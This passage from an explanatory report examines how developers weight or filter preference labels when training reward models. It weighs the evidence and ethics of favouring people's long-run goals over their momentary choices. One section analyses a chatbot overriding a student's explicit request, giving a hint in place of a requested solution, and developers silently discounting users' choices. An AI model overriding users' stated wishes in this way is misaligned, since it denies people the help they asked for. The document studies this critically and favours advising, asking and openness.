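where each L is the loss on one label and each w is that label's weight. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and filtering sets some of them to 0. Unlike the corrected losses, this method needs no assumed flip rate, but someone has to decide which labels deserve more weight.

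In the example with 70 labels for the full solution and 30 for the hint, doubling the weight of the 30 changes the split to 70 to 60. The fitted share for the solution falls from 70 to 54 per cent, and the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.15. If each hint label has a weight above 7/3, the hint has the larger share. Doubling all 100 weights would leave the split unchanged but give this pair more influence relative to other pairs.

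### Weights from estimated reliability

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. A program starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, then alternates between two steps.

The method first estimates the true answer to each question from its current estimates of the raters' accuracy. Suppose a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses A, and two raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time choose B. If A and B seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so there is an 80 per cent chance that A is right, even though B won the vote.

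Then the program updates each rater's accuracy. On this question, it credits the first rater with 0.8 of a right answer and the others with 0.2 each. It averages these credits over all of a rater's questions to get a new accuracy, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this to preference labels, with a tie as a third possible answer. They replace the majority vote with their program's estimate of the true preference, and drop every pair that the program classifies as a tie. They weight each remaining pair according to how much the reliable raters agree. For four equally reliable raters, the weight is 0.88 if they are unanimous, 0.59 if they split three to one and 0.50 if they split evenly.

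The tests used two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters judged each pair of answers. The table shows how often the trained models' answers to 500 difficult questions beat those of an older version of GPT-4, as judged by a language model.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
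| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Three of the four results improved, but only the first improvement was statistically significant. On HelpSteer2, both methods left the Llama model slightly worse than it was before training. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. Using the reliability estimates raised the Llama model's win rate there from 6.1 to 26.1 per cent, still well below its rate before training.

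The weights seem to have contributed little. When Huang and colleagues used them with ordinary majority votes, the Llama model's win rate on MultiPref was 42.5 per cent, lower than with ordinary DPO. It was 45.4 per cent with the new estimates of the true preference and no weights. Those estimates raised the share of pairs that counted as ties from 12 to 29 per cent on MultiPref and from 12 to 32 per cent on HelpSteer2, so on MultiPref the method trained on 19 per cent fewer pairs than ordinary DPO.

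The reliability scores should also be read with caution. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

### Weights from repeated questions

Asking raters the same question twice measures whether they agree with themselves rather than with one another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days, and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of cases. If labels in both rounds were flipped independently at the same rate, that rate would be 20 per cent. People were less consistent when they had called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on labels that said "much better". This makes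 the test labels more reliable, but the results are less informative about close comparisons.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of what people want robots to do in everyday scenes, uses each participant's measured consistency as the weight when it combines their answers. For a choice between two outputs, this would give inconsistent raters too much weight. Someone who clicks at random repeats their first answer half the time, so they would get half the weight of a perfectly consistent rater. If c is the share of answers a person repeats, a weight of 2c − 1 gives the random clicker 0 and the perfectly consistent rater 1. A person who repeats 68 per cent of their answers gets 0.36. This fits the estimate by Chowdhury and colleagues that training at a flip rate of 20 per cent takes 2.8 times as many labels, since 1/2.8 is about 0.36.

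Such weights are hard to estimate for individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20, someone whose true rate is 68 per cent could easily score anywhere from 48 to 88 per cent, which would give them a weight between 0 and 0.77. A single weight per person also ignores differences between topics, which in PluriHarms accounted for about half of the variation in Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency. Differences between people accounted for only about a ninth, so the same rater may deserve full weight on privacy but very little on nuclear engineering.

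With present bias, the weight a label gets for consistency depends on when the question is repeated. A student who is asked twice on the evening before a deadline will choose the solution both times and look reliable. If the developer asks once that evening and once a week earlier, the student will give different answers and look unreliable. Both labels will then lose weight, including the earlier one, which records what the student wanted on reflection.

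### Weights learned from a trusted set

A developer may have a small set of labels that they trust and a large set that they don't. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use the small set to find weights for the large one:

1. Give every label in the large set a weight of 1 and train a reward model.
2. Measure the model's loss on the trusted set.
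3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each label had counted slightly more.
4. Raise the weights of labels that would have reduced the loss, lower the others (but never below zero), and train again.

The third step must trace a label's effect through many updates of the model. To limit the computation, Driss and colleagues usually split a training run into ten segments and adjust the weights after each one. They also tried learning a rule that turns the text of a prompt and its two answers into a weight. The rule has only 4,609 adjustable numbers, however many labels there are, and a developer can apply it to labels collected later. The weights they learned with a reward model of half a billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

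Most of the training labels came from users of Arena, a platform where people compare chatbots' answers. One trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons in maths, science and coding that either came from qualified annotators or had verified answers. After ordinary training on 155,577 Arena labels, the average loss on a separate test set of the same kind as the trusted set was 0.663. Giving both answers an equal chance every time would score 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these questions from the Arena labels. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557.

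The weights also helped when the large set contained bad labels. Driss and colleagues added 10,000 labels that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, and the weights of these labels fell as the process went on. In another test, they mixed 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from a language model that agreed with people on 68 per cent of pairs. The mixture did worse than the human labels alone under ordinary training, but better with learned weights.

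Reserving some trusted labels for choosing weights can work better than training on all of them. In the test of this question, the best results at every budget came from using 250 trusted comparisons to guide the weights and training on the rest.

The method weights labels according to a chosen goal, so the same label may deserve a high weight for one purpose and a low one for another. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model that would rank chatbots in the same order as people's votes did. Across nine tests, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights chosen to minimise the usual loss on trusted comparisons, and 0.95 with weights chosen to improve the ranking itself.

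### Weights based on a person's long-run goals

None of the methods above accounts for what a rater wants over time. To do so, a developer would have to find out the rater's goal, decide which labels conflict with it, and choose how much to reduce those labels' weight.

For the first step, the developer could ask students at the start of term, when no deadline is near, what they want from the course. An open question would be safer than a list of worthy options, because people might just pick the option that sounds best. Suppose 100 students all say they want to be able to solve such problems unaided. On the evening before a deadline, 60 choose the full solution and 40 choose the hint.

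The second step is to judge whether each label conflicts with the rater's goal. A full solution doesn't always conflict with the goal of learning, since a student who has already tried the problem twice may learn most from reading one. The developer could ask the student, or have a language model read the goal, the conversation and the two outputs and estimate the chance of a conflict. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels conflict with the rater's goal, and the language model catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag 160 labels correctly and 80 wrongly, so a third of the labels that lose weight would come from people who were acting on their goals.

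The third step could use a rule such as

weight = 1 − a × p,

where p is the estimated chance of a conflict and a says how far the goal overrides the choice. At a = 0 the goal has no effect, and at a = 1 a certain conflict removes the label. If p is 0.8 for each of the 60 labels for the solution and 0 for the others, the solution's total is 60 × (1 − 0.8a) and the hint's is 40. The solution wins if a is below 0.42, and the hint wins if it is above. The labels can't tell the developer what a should be, because it expresses how much authority the student's earlier statement has over the later choice.

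Khambatta and colleagues did not need this number, because they asked people from the start what they ideally wanted to read and trained their recommender on the answers. A developer could also learn the weights, using labels that students gave well before any deadline as the trusted set and letting the program of Driss and colleagues find which other labels help to predict them. But the rule that assigns weights from text would take only the prompt and the answers as input. It could learn to discount labels on homework questions in general, but not to distinguish labels given the evening before a deadline from those given the week before. For that, it would also need the time when the student gave each label.

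### Fewer effective labels and reversed majorities

Unequal weights make an estimate depend more heavily on fewer labels. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels get a weight of 5 and the rest keep a weight of 1. The weights add up to 1,800 and their squares to 5,800, so the effective sample size is 1,800²/5,800, or about 559. The margin of error on a roughly even split rises from about 3 percentage points to about 4.

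Suppose the 800 ordinary labels come from the evening before a deadline, and 60 per cent of them favour the solution, while the 200 others come from a week earlier, and 30 per cent favour it. The solution wins with 54 per cent of the total without weights, but loses with 43 per cent once the weights are applied. Whether the earlier labels deserve the extra weight matters far more here than the lost precision.

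However, the formula counts labels, not people. If ten raters supplied the 200 labels, they would hold 56 per cent of the total weight, and the effective number of independent opinions would be much lower than 559.

Filtering can reverse a majority even when it doesn't depend on which output a person chose. Suppose 60 people favour A and 40 favour B. The developer tests everyone's consistency and drops 35 who favour A and 5 who favour B. That leaves 25 for A and 35 for B, so B wins. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that 18.6 per cent of verdicts on harm flipped when they removed the less consistent half of their annotators.

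Carelessness alone can't explain the reversal. If the 40 people the filter dropped had clicked at random, about half should have favoured A, and the chance of at least 35 doing so is less than one in a million. Supporters of A might hold their preference more weakly, or A might be a temptation that people choose on some days and reject on others. The developer can investigate by asking the 40 again at different times. The filtered verdict is also uncertain, because B's share of 58 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points.

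### Minority views treated as errors

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement work well if there is one right answer and people sometimes miss it, but they can go wrong when a minority wants something else. For example, suppose seven students and three teachers label many pairs. They all agree on half of the pairs, and on the other half the students prefer a solution and the teachers prefer a hint. The Dawid-Skene method will treat the students' answers as correct and estimate that the teachers are right half the time, which is no better than chance. It will then give the teachers' labels no weight on any pair, even though the teachers never answered carelessly.

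Disagreements of taste are common in the data that developers use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which Huang and colleagues later used too. Raters preferred different answers in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, after leaving out pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and found that more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. For example, one person had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters chose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Factual errors and similar faults, which some raters may have missed, played a part in only 14 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

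Zhang and colleagues judged these causes from the text, so the percentages are rough. Still, much of what the reliability method removes from these datasets appears to be differences in taste. Huang and colleagues report that the method gives high weights to factual questions and very low weights to creative writing and personal advice, although they say their estimated "true" preference is a statistical summary that doesn't assume a single correct answer. A model that learns little from labels on creative writing and personal advice keeps its original behavior there, which may suit the minority no better than the majority's choice would.

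A developer can keep these labels and record the disagreement instead. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict both an output's average score and how much people's scores vary. On MultiPref, their model picked the preferred answer in 66 per cent of cases, about as often as an ordinary reward model. It was better at identifying which pairs people disagree about, scoring 0.62 compared with the ordinary model's 0.46, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The developer could then have the chatbot ask what the user wants when preferences are likely to differ.

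Developers can check whose labels are being given less weight by asking raters the same questions more than once, which separates steady raters from careless ones. If raters with low reliability scores answer highly consistently, the developer is probably removing a point of view.

### Length, wording and mistakes in the trusted set

A weighting rule may also select for a feature of the text that happens to correlate with the labels it favours. Driss and colleagues found this when they tested three older methods, which estimate each label's effect on the trusted set and keep only the highest-scoring labels. In the full set of Arena labels, people preferred the shorter answer in 40 per cent of pairs. The table shows that share, and the reward model's loss on the science and coding test, when each method kept a tenth or nine-tenths of the labels.

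| Method | Shorter answer preferred, 10% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Shorter answer preferred, 90% kept | Test loss, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 81% | 1.74 | 42% | 0.64 |
| Influence functions | 57% | 1.76 | 41% | 0.63 |
| TRAK | 45% | 1.02 | 40% | 0.62 |

With a tenth of the labels, all three reward models did much worse than guessing. Driss and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to use length as a shortcut, but they say the audit doesn't prove this. Influence functions produced a much smaller shift in length than TracIn but an equally bad loss, so length can't be the only cause. The audit covers only these three methods, not the weights that Driss and colleagues learned with their own method.

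Some filters select labels by their wording. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts which words and parts of words are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. It then keeps the 5 per cent of examples where the language model is least likely to use the preferred words, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them. When used with DPO, this filter and an added reward for the preferred words raised the average score from a separate reward model from 57.7 to 61.6. On a second version of the dataset the average also rose, but the harmlessness score fell from 74.2 to 71.5. Word counts taken from everyone's labels mostly reflect the wording the majority prefers, so the filter may keep few labels from people who ask about different things or write in another language.

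Before training, a developer can compare the labels that gain weight with those that lose it. If the two groups differ in average length, formatting, topic or language, the developer can test whether the weights still help once those features are balanced.

Mistakes in a trusted set do more damage than the same number of mistakes elsewhere, because they change how much every other label counts. Suppose the large set contains 500 labels for the solution and 500 for the hint. The trusted set has 100 labels and should also be evenly split, but ten labels for the hint were recorded as labels for the solution, so the split is 60 to 40. Weights of 1.5 for the solution and 1 for the hint reproduce that split in the large set. As in the earlier example, the trained model could then write 58 solutions for every hint. In an unweighted pool of all 1,100 labels, the same ten mistakes would have moved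 the split by less than one percentage point.

A program can also fit the weights to chance quirks of the trusted set. In one of Driss and colleagues' experiments, the first few adjustments reduced the loss on new test pairs and later ones increased it. They used a further 100 comparisons to decide when to stop. This guards against fitting to quirks but not against a mistake that the annotators share, since test pairs from the same annotators would contain it too. To detect a shared mistake, a developer needs some labels from people who had no part in the trusted set.

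### People who learn which goal to state

If weights depend on raters' stated goals, raters have a reason to state the goal that gives them more influence. Suppose that people who say they want to learn get a weight of 5 and everyone else gets 1. At first, 200 of 1,000 raters say this, and they hold 56 per cent of the weight. Another 400 then notice that their feedback has little effect and start to say the same thing. The 600 now hold 88 per cent of the weight, although nobody's goals have changed. The effective sample size rises from 559 to 751, so a developer who watched only that number would think the data had improved.

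Paid raters could respond to consistency scores in the same way, by remembering their earlier answers or choosing whatever they think most people will choose.

A developer can reduce the incentive by asking about goals before telling anyone how the answers will be used, but that raises a question of consent and works only until people find out. Actions are harder to fake than stated goals, so students who say they want to learn could be given the option of locking the chatbot into giving only hints on the evening before a deadline, much as participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment could limit their own screen time. If a growing share of students state the goal but a shrinking share of those students use the lock, the statements are becoming less informative. But some sincere students will decline the lock because they expect to need an occasional solution, so declining it shouldn't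 count against any one student.

### Testing against unweighted training

To find out whether the weights helped, a developer has to train a second model without them and keep everything else the same. Filtering makes this harder, because a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps. When Driss and colleagues tested the three selection methods, they repeated the remaining labels until each dataset was back to its original size. For comparison, they also trained models after dropping the same share of labels at random. If dropping a fifth of the labels at random works as well as dropping the fifth with the lowest reliability scores, the scores have added nothing.

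The developer then needs to compare the two models on a test that the weights didn't shape. A model trained with more weight on labels that fit people's long-run goals will do better on a test made of such labels. Later judgments from other users, who have seen how the advice turned out, are a more independent standard, though they have the weaknesses of hindsight labels. The developer would need at least 400 such judgments to distinguish a real preference of 55 per cent for the weighted model from an even split.

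Reweighting can raise a reward model's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy for one group. Suppose 80 per cent of users are students and 20 per cent are teachers, and an unweighted model predicts both groups' preferences correctly 70 per cent of the time. Reweighting raises the figure for students to 74 per cent and lowers it for teachers to 58 per cent. Overall accuracy rises to 70.8 per cent, so a developer who reports only that figure will report a small improvement. The developer could have seen the risk before training by adding up each group's weights. If teachers supplied 300 of 1,000 labels with an average weight of 0.25, and students supplied the rest with an average weight of 1, reweighting reduced the teachers' share of the total weight from 30 per cent to under 10 per cent.

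## Whether the long-run preference should prevail

Suppose a developer gives less weight to labels from the evening before a deadline, because the students who gave them had said that they wanted to learn. The developer has taken a side between two preferences of the same student. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some of a person's choices conflict with their long-run goals.
2. When they conflict, the goals better express what is good for the person.
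3. Other people, or a program, can recognise the conflict.
4. Acting on the goal works out better than following the choice or asking the person.

The argument depends on all four. A developer who is 80 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 per cent sure that they all hold.

The argument for the long-run preference applies well to a smoker who wants to quit, but less well to a saver who later regrets having denied herself too much, a law student whose family chose her goal, or a medical student who has changed her mind about medicine.

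### Whether people see their own choices as mistakes

A student who chooses a hint a week ahead and the solution when the evening comes has conflicting preferences, but may not mind the conflict. How much people will pay to change their own future behaviour is better evidence than the conflict alone that a choice goes against a goal.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, measured how much 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest valued extra visits by their future selves. They asked members how often they expected to visit over the next four weeks, and how much they would pay for a bonus on each visit. A member who expects to go eight times gains about $8 from an extra $1 per visit, so one who would pay $10 for it probably values the bonus partly because it will make them go more often. On average, members valued each extra visit at between $1.78 and $3.00.

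Carrera and colleagues also estimated that members had an average β of 0.55, a stronger bias than the meta-analyses found, but believed it was 0.84. Their estimate of the later benefit of a visit was $9.66. A member with these values goes to the gym when the effort costs less than $5.31 (0.55 × $9.66), but expects to go whenever it costs less than $8.11 (0.84 × $9.66). If the member gave later benefits their full weight, they would go whenever it cost less than $9.66.

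Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people more directly whether they wanted to be consistent. 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, read abstract rules for making choices and decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. One rule was that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are available. The participants then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break such rules. For example, someone might pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 from three lotteries, then switch to a 40 per cent chance of $6, which was also among the three, when the third lottery was removed.

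Finally, the researchers showed people each rule they had endorsed beside the choices that broke it. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any decision at any stage could determine how much they earned.

Between 82 and 90 per cent of participants endorsed each of the six rules. Only about one in ten endorsed the opposite rules, which the researchers had included to catch people who would agree to anything. Endorsing a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who endorsed a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. In 37 per cent of cases they kept both the rule and the choices.

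When participants gave up either the rule or the choice that violated it, they gave up the choice more than three times as often. People can evidently hold a principle, act against it, and regard the act as the mistake. The cases in which participants kept both are harder to interpret. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes a rival view, that people consider their violations rational and maintain them intentionally.

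The results may not carry over to present bias. Revising a choice between lotteries takes no willpower, but a student who switches to the hint may lose an hour's sleep. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest studying rules about consistency over time in the same way, but none of their six rules was of this kind. Their participants also corrected themselves after seeing the conflict, so the results better support showing people a contradiction than resolving it for them.

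### Arguments for the long-run view

Economists often judge a present-biased person's choices by a rule that Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed in 1999. The rule is to value the options as the person would if none of the consequences were immediate, which means setting β to 1. In the earlier example, where the solution is worth 4 and the hint 6, a student with a β of 0.5 prefers the solution on the evening before the deadline, but by this rule the hint is better by 2.

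One argument for the rule is that the student nearly always agrees with it. If the developer asked on each of the 30 days before the deadline, the student would choose the hint every time, and would choose the solution only on the evening itself. But the student has to do the work that evening, so it isn't obvious that 30 answers given while rested outweigh one given when the student has to stay up.

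LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* discusses another argument, from the philosopher David Brink. Making one person worse off to benefit another seems unjust unless the first person gets something in return. When someone gives up a benefit now for a larger one later, the same person bears the loss and receives the gain, so "compensation is automatic". The 6 at the exam compensates the student for the 4 they gave up. This supports counting benefits equally regardless of when they arrive, but it doesn't establish how large the benefits are or who can best judge them.

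People do not always judge better when they plan than when they act, so the long-run preference should not automatically prevail. *Which side are you on?* (Read, 2006) discusses the ethics of self-command, in which people hold themselves to their earlier plans. Although people can overvalue a reward because it is near, a student who plans on Sunday to work on Thursday can also underestimate the burden because it is still days away.

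The rule also depends on a model that can be wrong about people. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, describe the model as useful but clearly not "correct". For example, doubt about a delayed payment can look like present bias. Someone who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that tomorrow's $110 won't arrive may choose $100 today out of caution. An adviser who mistook that caution for bias would tell them to wait, at an expected loss of $6.50.

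People who save too much are a problem for anyone who equates the long-run preference with self-denial. Suppose a holiday at 30 would be worth 10 to a saver, and the same money would be worth 6 to her at 70. She plans to save the money, does so, and at 70 wishes she had gone on holiday. O'Donoghue and Rabin's rule counts every year equally, so it favours the holiday and supports her later regret rather than her lifelong plan.

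In 2006 the marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported that regret at choosing work or thrift over pleasure tends to grow with time, while regret at indulging tends to fade. *Self-Control for the Righteous* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2002) describes consumers who find it hard to choose a luxury such as a cruise over saving for a child's education, and so may commit to the luxury in advance. A developer who assumed that long-run goals always favour work or thrift would push such people further towards choices they already regret.

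A goal can also be stable without being the person's own. Every September, a law student tells a chatbot that she wants to be a barrister, because her parents expect it, but she spends her evenings asking it for comments on her short stories. If the developer discounted her evening choices, the chatbot would be enforcing her parents' preference. But she may sincerely want to honour her parents, so the developer can't simply ignore the goal. It would help to know whether she would keep the goal if her parents had no opinion.

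### Whether there is a true preference to find

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a standard that doesn't favor either of a person's conflicting choices. Roughly, it ranks X above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. Suppose a chatbot can offer a student a solution, a hint or a page of irrelevant text. The student chooses the hint a week ahead and the solution on the evening itself, but never the irrelevant text. The standard ranks both the solution and the hint above the irrelevant text, but neither above the other. Bernheim argues for defining welfare by choice because inferring a person's well-being from their choices, or measuring it directly, raises serious conceptual difficulties.

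The standard never overrules a choice, but it does not rank the one pair that the developer needs to rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, in which an economist sets aside a choice if conditions at the time impaired the person's ability to take in information, process it or carry out a decision. If the smoker lights a cigarette before she notices what she is doing, the economist can set that choice aside, and quitting may then rank above smoking.

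The student's choice that evening is different, because they have read both outputs and know that the hint will help in the exam. To set this choice aside, the developer would need separate evidence that the student was impaired, such as signs that they were too tired to understand the outputs. Treating the choice of the solution as evidence of impairment would be circular.

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that the approach treats a human being as a consistent, rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be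 consistent.

In an experiment with coffee mugs, the median student who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12, while the median student who had just received a mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit, whichever a cafeteria displays more prominently. In Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's influential version of purification, Joe's true preference is what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe "SuperReasoner". He knows exactly how enjoyable the cake is and how healthy the fruit is, but he may still find no answer to whether enjoyment or health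 matters more. If so, he can follow the display, as Joe does, without making a mistake. Self-control doesn't help, because he has reached no conclusion to stick to.

The same difficulty arises with the student. Perfect self-control would help them carry out a decision, but it would not settle how much a night's sleep should count against an exam next month.

Hausman defends purification by arguing that preferences are judgments about everything a person considers relevant, so people can be mistaken about them. He lists short-sightedness and addiction among the flaws that distort preferences. Infante and colleagues respond that even on Hausman's account, sound reasoning need not produce a ranking of every pair of options.

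Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification doesn't require an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, or how well a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. This answers the complaint about imaginary reasoners. But the developer can't determine which preference to follow from coherence alone, because the student could become coherent either by accepting the hint or by giving up the goal of learning.

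The criticism is weaker in the smoker's case. If she thinks she shouldn't be smoking as she lights a cigarette, nobody has to reconstruct a hidden preference, because she already knows she is acting against her own judgment. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two competing systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails, though they are more sceptical about applying it to everyday inconsistencies. A student who says "I should take the hint, but give me the solution" resembles the smoker, while one who says "Tonight I need the sleep more" has weighed the options and changed their mind since the week before.

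### Recognising the conflict from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that developers can't tell from behaviour alone which choices are mistakes, so they need other evidence. A request for commitment looks promising as evidence because the person asks for the restriction themselves, though people sometimes commit themselves by mistake.

Carrera and colleagues offered gym members a choice between $80 unconditionally and $80 only if they visited a minimum number of times in four weeks. The conditional offer can pay less but never more, so it makes sense mainly for people who want help with self-control. Sixty-four per cent of members chose it when it required 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12, and 32 per cent when it required 16. The researchers also offered $80 on condition that members visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these contracts.

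Carrera and colleagues report that about half the gym members who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. It is hard to see how both could serve the same person's goal. The researchers found no sign that members had simply confused the two contracts, and they attribute part of the demand to members misjudging what the contracts were worth. The researchers also told some members how often they had gone in the past and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. These members became more aware of their present bias but less likely to take a contract to go more often.

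Members who were randomly assigned the 12-visit condition went 3.51 more times than they otherwise would have. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left the people who took them worse off on average, by $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16. Many missed the target and lost the $80, while others put off their visits and then went too often towards the end.

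*When Commitment Fails* describes a similar problem with savings accounts for people on low incomes. Clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The accounts greatly increased average bank savings, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money.

These results don't show that commitment is always a mistake. Part of the harm came from financial penalties, which a free screen-time limit doesn't have. Carrera and colleagues caution that other contracts might do better. In their setting, they estimate that paying everyone a fixed amount per visit would do much more good than the contracts while raising average attendance by the same amount.

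A developer who offers students a hints-only setting could use the researchers' check by separately offering a solutions-only setting. If many students accept both, accepting the hints-only setting is poor evidence that a student wants to learn.

Stated goals can also go out of date. The medical student said a year ago that she wanted to be a surgeon, but she gave up on medicine months ago and now skips her anatomy revision to learn carpentry. A program that compared her statement with her behaviour would wrongly find a conflict. *How should we treat our future selves?* describes a future self's "right to an open present", a claim to follow her own principles. Holding the student to last year's goal would deny her this right. But under the same theory, people are responsible for the predictable effects of their choices on their later selves, so it doesn't excuse every indulgence.

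| Person | Stated goal | What she does | A question that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Quit | Smokes | Do you think you should be smoking this? |
| Saver | Save | Saves | Looking back, do you wish you had spent more? |
| Law student | Become a barrister | Writes stories | Would you keep this goal if your parents had no opinion? |
| Medical student | Become a surgeon | Learns carpentry | Is this still your goal? |

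A program that looked only for mismatches between goals and behaviour would treat the smoker, the law student and the medical student alike, and would miss the saver.

### Advising, asking and silently reweighting

Even when a goal deserves priority, acting on it without asking the student may not give the best result. Suppose a chatbot flags 240 requests for a full solution as conflicting with the student's goal. It is right in 160 cases, where a hint would be 2 points better than the solution, and wrong in the other 80, where a hint would be 2 points worse. If it gives a hint in all 240 cases, the students gain 320 points and lose 160, for a net gain of 160.

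Now suppose the chatbot asks each student which they want, and the interruption makes each of them worse off by 0.2, a total loss of 48. If the 80 keep the solution and half of the 160 choose the hint, the net gain is 160 − 48 = 112. Asking does better than overriding only if more than 65 per cent of the 160 choose the hint. But if a wrong hint makes a student worse off by 4, perhaps because they miss the deadline, overriding produces no net gain and asking still gains 112. These figures measure the students' good by the long-run rule, which favours overriding.

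Advising needs the least justification. A chatbot could remind the student that they wanted to learn to solve these problems unaided, then provide whatever they ask for. A mistaken reminder wastes a few seconds. Constant reminders would be nagging, though, and the chatbot should have some reason to think the student still has that goal.

Asking the student leaves the decision to them, but the developer still chooses when to ask and has to justify that choice, because the timing can determine the answer. One compromise is to ask in advance whether the student wants a hints-only setting, and to let them cancel it on the evening itself, after a short wait.

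Justifying silent reweighting takes all four premises and a reason for keeping it secret, because students can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Reweighting in training also affects people who never gave a label. If a developer gives less weight to students' choices of full solutions, the chatbot may offer only a hint to a nurse who is checking a dose and needs the answer.

Professional duties offer one way to decide which of these acts are acceptable. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for designing and auditing AI systems whose operators are fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. The law imposes these duties when one party has power over another and no contract could specify everything the other party would want. Many uses of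 AI meet both conditions. Most people don't read the terms they agree to, and a student could hardly list every situation in which they would rather have a hint.

In Benthall and Shekman's procedure, the designer first establishes what the system is for and whom it serves. The designer then assesses those people's best interests, combines them if there are several people, and builds the system to be loyal to them. A chatbot built this way could tell a student that a request conflicts with their goal, much as a financial adviser might warn a client who wants to empty a pension.

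An adviser who has warned a client still may not ignore them. Benthall and Shekman's examples of existing duties include an investment adviser's duty to carry out instructions well and a health care provider's duty to obtain informed consent. They also list duties other researchers have suggested for AI assistants, such as being open about what the system is trying to achieve and asking for the user's input when appropriate. Secretly discounting a user's choices is hard to reconcile with either.

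Some fiduciary rules put an expert standard ahead of individual wishes. In trust law, the prudent investor rule requires trustees to follow accepted investment theory. This works because beneficiaries mostly want the same thing, sound management of the money. People want many different things from a chatbot, so one that followed an expert view that hints teach better than solutions would suit only some of them.

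A duty of loyalty would also forbid corrections that mainly serve the company. A hint usually leads to more messages than a full solution, so a company that profits from long conversations has a motive to conclude that its users want to learn. An outside auditor could check the evidence for that conclusion. Benthall and Shekman describe this area of law as unsettled and take no position on which systems should have fiduciary duties.

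Reweighting is easier to defend if the developer is open about it. The developer could tell raters in advance that labels from the evening before a deadline will count for less, let them object, and use the resulting model only for students who have turned on the hints-only setting. A smoker could similarly permit a quitting app to hold her to her goal, and withdraw that permission later.

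## Choosing an objective when the system can change what people want

A chatbot that a student uses every week can affect whether the student keeps a long-term goal. So far, reweighting has been a choice between preferences people already had. When the trained system also shapes later preferences, the developer's weights affect the labels people will give next.

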